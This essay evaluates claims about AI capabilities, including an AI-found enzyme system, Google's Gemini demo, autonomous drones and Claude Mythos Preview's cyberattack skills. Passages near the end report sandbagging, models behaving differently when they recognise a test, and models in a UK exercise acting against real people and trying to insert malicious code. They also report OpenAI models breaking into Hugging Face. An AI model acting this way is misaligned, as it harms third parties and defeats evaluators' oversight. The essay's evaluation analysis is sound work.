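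*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents, which are copies of a model that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, did the work. One agent ran each task and a second reviewed it. After 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, they had filed 19 reports for people to read. The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA beside an odd enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems that biologists had already described and looked for earlier papers.

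Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years, and Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports why he was suspicious. The enzymes are rare, and the repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, yet the agents found them within a day. Claude had also used data from the same 2022 experiment that Mestre's group had used to identify the repeats. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations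 and that its biologists could not see them.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that information about his research may have reached the model in training, or that people may have guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible.

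There is little public evidence for the first explanation. The experiment's data were published and recorded the RNA that such viruses produce during an infection, so anyone checking whether the repeats were active had good reason to use the data. Claude could also have learned of the enzymes without seeing any private conversations, because a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering them in 2023, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The application would not necessarily explain the repeats, which Anthropic presents as an important part of Claude's contribution. Outsiders also can't confirm Anthropic's denial, because they can't inspect the training data.

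Anthropic's own documents contain better evidence of human help. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's announcement with its technical report. In the announcement, Anthropic limited its scientists' part to "the initial prompt and the lab work", but in the report it wrote that after the search, which ran without people, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. The scientists also gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not publish their exact prompts.

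Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He considers such models very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the model more credit because it was given a broad direction and then had to identify what was interesting on its own.

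These views are compatible. Experts chose a promising field and later led the analysis, while the agents, by Anthropic's account, picked out the pattern alone. That supports the claim that Claude can notice something worth studying in a vast database, but not the claim that it can carry a discovery from start to finish. The first claim holds even if Mestre was first, because a model that independently rediscovered his unpublished result would have shown the same skill. It would be much weaker if the model had already seen the answer. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs. It could also ask the model what lies beside these enzymes without giving it a database to search. A correct description of the repeats would suggest prior knowledge, although a wrong one would not rule it out.

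The finding also shows less about gene editing than Amodei's first description suggested. He suspected the system might be a new editing mechanism, but Anthropic's scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active.

### Altered conditions

A demonstration can also mislead when the model did the work, but under easier conditions than those shown. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a film of about six minutes. A person draws a duck, plays guessing games and makes hand gestures, and a voice responds within moments as if it were watching and listening.

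Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage along with written prompts. In the film's YouTube description, Google disclosed that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the model had watched no live video. Google published some of the actual prompts in a post for developers. The voice in the film recognises rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, whereas the prompt in the post includes pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that they are part of a game.

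Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, defended the film, saying that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that Google had made it to inspire developers. If so, the film was fair evidence that the model could interpret pictures with some help. But the film was impressive because the model seemed to follow a live scene and decide for itself which moments mattered, and the film was no evidence that it could do either.

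Such a system soon followed. In May 2024 Google showed a prototype assistant, Project Astra, that talked about what a phone's camera was pointed at, and this time Google said it had filmed each part in one take and in real time. By the end of that year both Google and OpenAI let users talk to a model about live video.

### The missing comparison

Even an honest film of a reliable system rarely shows what people could have done without it. Suppose 12 of 20 novices complete a difficult laboratory plan with a new model's help. If 2 of 20 similar novices manage it with a search engine, the model makes a large difference. If 11 do, the model makes almost no difference, and the one-person gap could easily be due to chance. A film of the 12 successes would look the same in both cases.

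The enzyme search can be partly compared with human work. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so getting an answer in 21.5 hours saves a lot of time. But Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, the year before Anthropic released Claude, so a specialist with ordinary tools could get at least that far. Programs that scan DNA for regularly spaced repeats have existed since the 2000s. A fairer test would be to run one of them on the same database, have a biologist read the results, and count the interesting systems and false leads each approach found.

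Comparisons between models need the same care. A developer who gives the new model better tools and more time than the old one will credit the model with an improvement that may come from the tools or the extra time. A small improvement isn't reassuring if last year's model could already do something dangerous, because the danger was already there last year.

### Who chose the target

In a demonstration of an autonomous weapon, the hidden human help may be a person deciding what to attack. A film of a strike can't show whether the software chose the target, a pilot chose it over a radio link, or someone entered its coordinates before take-off. Flying in formation proves little about autonomy, because drones in public light shows do it by following paths computed beforehand.

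The best-known claim about such a weapon came from a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on Libya. Its March 2021 report described fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from the area around Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

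The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or confirm that one had killed anybody that way, though many news outlets took its statement to mean that a machine had decided on its own to kill people for the first time. The panel also did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. Wreckage can identify the type of drone, but a damaged Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. The missing data link doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, since a soldier can select a target, lock the weapon onto it and then lose contact. The word "remotely" could even describe ordinary piloting.

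STM, the manufacturer, had advertised that the drone could work autonomously. After the report came out, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to make the first claim and a reputation to protect when it made the second, so neither is strong evidence. The report makes it likely that the weapon was in Libya and plausible that it attacked without a pilot, but it can't support the claim that this was the first autonomous killing.

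In January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a test of a drone swarm by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. It reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and that the drones could divide tasks among themselves and keep working through jamming. If the number is true, software must make most of the decisions, or people must have made them in advance, because a soldier who took ten seconds to choose a target for each of 200 drones would need 33 minutes. But the broadcast can't show whether anyone off camera was helping, or whether the drones could tell a tank from a tractor in a place where they had not rehearsed.

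Reports from Ukraine make a smaller but more specific claim. The Wall Street Journal reported in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) that Ukrainian troops were using software from the company Swarmer, usually with three drones at a time. People set the target area and authorised the strike, and the drones determined among themselves which would attack and when. This claim is easier to check because it assigns each decision to a person or to the software.

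Outsiders could test a swarm by jamming its radio links and moving the targets after launch. If the drones still found the targets, neither a pilot using radio nor stored coordinates could explain it. The claimant would have to let someone else choose the new positions and check that no drone trailed a fibre-optic cable, which could carry a pilot's commands despite the jamming.

### When a poor performance misleads

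A failed or modest demonstration can lead outsiders to underestimate a system. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but that a failure doesn't show the model lacks the ability. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts.

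Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, which are flaws that let data spill past the memory reserved for it. A Google team then ran the same model with new scaffolding in a project called Naptime. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who took 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 14, even counting only first attempts.

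A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If a tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to have this 2% success rate or no ability at all, ten failures should lower the tester's estimate that it has the ability only from 50% to 45%. After 100 failures, the estimate should be about 12%. Better tools could still let the model succeed where it failed, and no number of repeated attempts with the old tools would reveal that.

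Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people. If testers are better than any likely attacker at getting results from a model, and they still fail, attackers will probably fail too. Testers can gain this advantage by using a version without safety training or by training a copy for the dangerous task, provided nobody steals the model. Testers may well be better than an amateur, but a state with its own specialists could be better still. Barnett and Thiergart also thought in 2024 that later models might need less scaffolding, which would make a failure more informative than it was for GPT-4 Turbo.

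The model may also be holding back. A public version may refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained it to, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have complied. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to overcome this by training the model on worked examples of the task until it performs as well as it can. This method depends on people being able to write the examples, so it works for known types of software flaw but can't be relied on to bring out a skill that no human has.

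## Testing the claims made for a restricted AI model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at cyberattacks to release to the public. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers got hold of a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free usage. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model, also for a small group of companies.

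Most people who argued about Anthropic's claim could not try the model. But within two months a government institute, academic researchers and several software projects had published results that outsiders can compare with the claim.

### Finding flaws and building attacks

Anthropic claimed a large advance in two skills, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker might use, and an exploit is a working program that takes advantage of such a flaw. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it.

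Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy judged whether the reported vulnerabilities were real and important. One of them had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

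The main evidence for the second skill was a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The researchers gave both models flaws from the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, Opus 4.6 reached the third of five severity levels once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten targets.

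Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of documents about some of the flaws, so that it could later prove it had held those documents. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this rate held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. That assumption is very uncertain because Anthropic sent the reviewers the most severe reports first, and the model may have been wrong more often about the others.

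### The sceptics' arguments

Critics objected that the Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. A success in the test would therefore not have given an attacker control of a Firefox user's machine. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the omission, but only in a footnote. They also reported that the model had once got through a browser's barriers by combining four flaws, but in April they could offer only a fingerprint as evidence.

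The 181 successes are also closer to two exploits built many times over than to 181 different ones. Anthropic's system card, a long technical document about the model, describes the design of the test, and the online copy *Firefox 147* reproduces that description. The researchers made five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 in all, and 181 of them (72.4%) ended in full control. Nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, according to *Section 3* of the same copy. When the researchers removed those two flaws, the rate of full control fell to 4.4%, which would be 11 attempts in 250. The comparison with Opus 4.6 still holds, because the older model had the same two flaws available and reached full control only twice.

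Sceptics also wanted a comparison with ordinary tools. Carlini and colleagues compared the model mainly with other Claude models, and did not report what a team of specialists could have found for the same money. They gave a partial comparison with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and detect crashes. A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had survived years of fuzzing. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem.

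Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, made the most widely quoted objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he showed eight small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and a second partly explained it.

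But Fort had already isolated the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to work out where to look. Fort acknowledged this, and a reader soon pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw when shown the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the faulty code reported a flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

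Together, the six models were only 1.5 times as likely to flag faulty code as sound code. If one function in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, a flag raises the probability that a function is flawed from 0.1% to 0.15%, and somebody would still have to check almost everything. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right all six times, which is promising, but its three correct answers on repaired code are a small sample. A model that wrongly flags 20% of sound functions would pass three such checks about half the time.

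*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, describes an experiment closer to Anthropic's method. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. Fort, by contrast, had told the models which calculation to examine when asking about OpenBSD.

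Fort replies that a good system narrows the search before any model looks at the code, so the system matters more than the model. Some of AISLE's results support this. The essay notes that AISLE later found the FreeBSD flaw again using cheap models and such a system, though AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle.

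The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Carlini and colleagues had advised defenders to start using the models already on sale, which they called "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at building exploits. Fort asked his small models how they might exploit a flaw but did not have them build anything. He accepted that models like Mythos are ahead in the inventive part of exploiting flaws, though he expected the gap to narrow if the other models had proper tools.

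The last objection is that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. A model too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity, and Anthropic planned to charge partners once the free credits ran out. But a company with a real breakthrough wants publicity just as much, so the motive is little evidence either way. The critics have interests too. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who called the announcement marketing hype, relied mainly on research by AISLE, which the essay reports he advises. The partner programme is better evidence than anyone's motives. A developer with nothing new would take a big risk by giving engineers at Google and Microsoft access to its model, although partners with free access also have little reason to complain in public.

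### Simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. The first tasks in its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, are puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the puzzles rated expert level. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

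AISI also built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

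These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against good defences.

On the other hand, AISI may have underestimated the model. It allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

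### Benchmarks for building exploits

Anthropic's best answer to the complaint about Firefox came on 22 May in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reported results on two new benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Researchers linked to Carnegie Mellon University built one of them, ExploitBench, from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs in Chrome. They left V8's security barrier switched on, and a program checks the results. Over six attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of the 41. No other model did so for any flaw with the same tools, though one succeeded on two flaws with a system of its own.

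Full control of V8 is roughly control of one browser tab, so the test still doesn't include the barrier between the tab and the computer. Each model also received the repair for the flaw, which shows where the flaw is. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model builds exploits, not whether it can find flaws.

The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with most protections turned off and a two-hour time limit. Mythos Preview built 157 successful exploits and Opus 4.6 built 15. Both models sometimes exploited a different flaw from the one they had been given. Including those successes raises the totals to 226 and 36, which reduces Mythos Preview's advantage from about ten times to about six. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. The ExploitBench team then checked the results and full records, which makes an invented success unlikely.

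*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of that line, scoring at the level the line gives for about November. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, but even the lower end is ahead of the trend.

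The index depends partly on Anthropic. Much of the jump comes from four tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark on software that holds cryptocurrency. Anthropic ran its own models on the first two and helped develop the last. AISI designed and ran its own tests, which show a similar jump, so its results matter more than their share of the index suggests.

### The confusion over GPT-5.5

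On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer success than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also did better on some of the puzzles. If a publicly available model was nearly as good, Anthropic seemed to have exaggerated either how much Mythos Preview had advanced or how dangerous it was.

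But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the partners had received a stronger one, which Epoch AI calls the April version. When AISI tested a newer version, the model finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished the industrial simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts this time.

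Ten attempts per model are too few to measure such a gap well. Suppose the two models were equally good and nine of their 20 combined attempts at the 32-step attack succeeded. Mythos Preview would get six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result on the industrial simulation, where Epoch AI reports that every other model scored zero.

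The comparison was also hard because many of the tests were too easy for both models. AISI's set of shorter tasks includes only six that it expects to take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth whenever AISI lifted the limit. When two models both get full marks, only a harder test can show which is more capable. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were harder, and Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on both. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months.

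People who called the two models nearly equal were therefore right about the version and tests they had seen, but wrong to extend that conclusion to the model Anthropic's partners were using.

### Counting flaws in real software

No good benchmark existed for finding unknown flaws in source code, so Epoch AI used public records to count the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

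The rise is large, but searching also increased greatly. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. The public records don't show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. To find out, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same code and budget, and have people check the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

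The most impressive figures come from Firefox. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed a record 423 security flaws in April, and that Mythos Preview had found 271 of them. Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find and report 112 Firefox bugs, so the 271 were not simply easy flaws that nobody had looked for. But some of the credit belongs to a new system Mozilla had built, in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw. The total is also a poor measure of how many complete attacks were possible. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that a number of the flaws would be useful only to an attacker who had already broken through another part of the browser.

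The result was very different for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had been promised access to Mythos Preview, but somebody else ran the scan and sent him a report. The report, which Stenberg (2026) describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen for confirmed vulnerabilities.

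Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but said it might do much better on other software. He also praised AI tools in general as far better at finding flaws than the older kind. Epoch AI suggested that the earlier tools had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. The essay on the sceptics' arguments adds that curl is an unusually clean and narrow target.

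Later events make that defence less convincing, because curl still contained many flaws. Fort said in a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE had found six confirmed vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan. In May, Stenberg had counted 188 published vulnerabilities in the project's history. By the autumn the total was 215, and in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October. He rated one of them as high severity, only the third to get that rating since 2021. He doesn't say who found these flaws, and some may have entered the code after May. But they are unlikely to all be new, so the scan probably missed many.

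The model may still be able to find those flaws, since this was one scan, set up by one person, and another attempt with different instructions might have found more. The curl result is good evidence against the suggestion in some of the coverage that Mythos Preview made every flaw visible at once. It is weaker evidence about how the model compares with others, because nobody gave other models the same code on the same day.

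The essay cites contrary evidence published by XBOW, a security company with access to the model. XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at identifying possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. XBOW also found GPT-5.5 much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but was less sure that it was one in finding flaws. It thought the model was very good at finding them, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had also been very good, and that nobody could tell how much more the new one would find for the same money. The model's main advantage might be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Skill at building exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves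 that a flaw is real.

This verdict fits the evidence well. The evidence about exploits was already strong by late May, so it would have been wrong to dismiss the whole announcement because of the curl scan. But the thousands of reported flaws did not prove that only this model could have found them.

### What has happened since June 2026

Anthropic's later public releases have not tested its warning in the most obvious way, which would be to release the model to everyone and watch. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which it built on a successor to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Selected defenders could use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable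 5 is out for public use* reports that the number of partner organisations had grown from about 50 to about 200.

An observer can learn almost nothing about whether the unrestricted model is dangerous from the lack of disasters after 9 June. If the restrictions worked, Fable 5 would have caused little harm whether Anthropic's original claim was true or exaggerated.

Anthropic has kept widening access for defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product, and in October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who apply. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and the six-month mark passed in late November. AISI found that models anyone can download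 had been catching up in cybersecurity, but warned that this didn't show how soon they would match the latest jump.

Two accidents in July provided some real-world evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet without permission. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and that in the worst case a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These were attempts, so they are better evidence of how the model behaves than of what it can achieve.

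In the other accident, OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a successful attack on a real company, a kind of evidence that AISI's tests on undefended networks could not provide. It makes the general claim about models of this generation more believable, though it doesn't show what Mythos Preview could have done.

Later findings in curl were also minor. At the end of October, the project joined a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software. The service soon reported 45 vulnerabilities, rating 44 low and one medium. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs with no security importance, and three were not bugs. For the remaining report, the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

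So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the system greatly overestimated how many mattered. Anthropic, by contrast, reported 89% agreement on severity in April. The comparison is imperfect because Stenberg doesn't know which model the service uses and curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Even so, a program's maintainers may judge reports of its flaws more strictly than reviewers paid by the company that found them.

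### The limits of outside testing

Outside testers can judge a restricted model only through the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can ask questions and read the answers. At the next, they can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest, they can inspect everything and retrain the model. Testers also need information, such as the results of the developer's own tests.

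More access helps testers find hidden abilities, and having time to repeat a surprising result makes them less likely to exaggerate it. But a tester with more access could also leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms.

Outside testers often have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks, and often had to share one usage-capped connection. Testing only one version can also mislead, as it did with Mythos Preview, whose success rate on the 32-step attack doubled between AISI's first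 report and its later one.

Large tests are also expensive. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. Ten attempts would cost up to $125,000 and still leave a wide margin of error. New test material can cost even more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished flaw can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers would also be bidding against governments that want the flaws for attacks.

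Developers usually grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on a company's "good side". This gives testers a reason to be careful about harsh conclusions, though AISI and others published the weaknesses they found in Mythos Preview.

Models are also getting better at noticing when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that o3, an OpenAI model, writes before it acts. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the model secretly broke rules 24.2% of the time, up from 13.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning this way.

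Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to catch when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned this in its written reasoning in only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants testers to have the same internal access as the developer's own staff. Apollo has an interest in this because its business is testing models, but Anthropic's figures support its argument.

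The exploits that Mythos Preview built are still evidence of its abilities, because recognising a test can't give a model a skill it lacks. Test recognition would matter more if a later model failed the same tasks, since that model might be failing on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

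## Proving a capability without revealing it

Testers need access to a model, which its developer may have good reasons to refuse. But a claimant can sometimes prove something about a secret without revealing it, for example by publishing a result that anyone can check, a fingerprint of a hidden document, or a cryptographic proof. Each of these covers only the claimant's exact statement, which is often narrower than the claim the public hears.

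### Results that anyone can check

The encryption method RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy for a computer, but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products, including one called RSA-260, and offered prizes for factoring them. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone can confirm this with a single division.

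*New RSA number factored*, a blog post from the same day, prints RSA-260 and both factors. The factors end in 080,581 and 678,379. Multiplying these endings gives 54,664,458,199, which has the same last six digits as RSA-260. A forger could easily make six digits match, but a computer can multiply the full factors and check all 260 digits in a fraction of a second. Nobody has to trust Lu, and the factors don't reveal how he found them.

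Lu at first mentioned only "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke, and Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI. The magazine's presumption that he had tried random primes until one divided the number can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. A machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰³ seconds to try them all.

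Six days later Lu published a technical description. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he had used a well-known factoring method and open-source software, which he had heavily optimised for graphics processors (GPUs). The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, over about two weeks. Cognition's Devin AI agents helped write and optimise the code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The factors would have been the same without Devin, so they don't show how much the agents contributed.

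The same is true of the next record. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, compared with 862 for RSA-260. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors and describes it as a number "I factored with Claude". *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the computation ran on idle GPUs. "With Claude" could describe an engineer who asked for help with a few functions, or one who gave an instruction and waited. Logs of the agents' work would help show which happened. A better test would be to give engineers without AI the same task and budget.

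Neither record shows that anyone can break the RSA keys in common use, which have at least 2,048 binary digits. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

Someone who can break RSA can easily prove it by publishing factors, so their absence is evidence against a claim. When a researcher claimed in 2023 to have cracked 2,048-bit RSA with a quantum computer, Munch-Andersen (2023) replied in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA* that someone with a much better method would have included the solution to an RSA challenge number. Suppose 95% of people who had such a method and announced it would include a solution. A missing solution is then 20 times as likely if the claim is false, and it lowers a 20% prior probability that the claim is true to about 1.2%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a spy agency that has the method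 and says nothing.

Few dangerous capabilities produce a result that proves the capability and is safe to publish. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw would prove that someone can build one, but publishing it would give attackers a way to use the flaw.

### Commitments

A claimant who can't yet publish a document can publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. In a toy version, A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on. You multiply each letter's value by its position in the word, add the results and keep the last two digits. FLAW gives 6 + 24 + 3 + 92 = 125, so its fingerprint is 25. A researcher could publish 25 today and reveal the word next year, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

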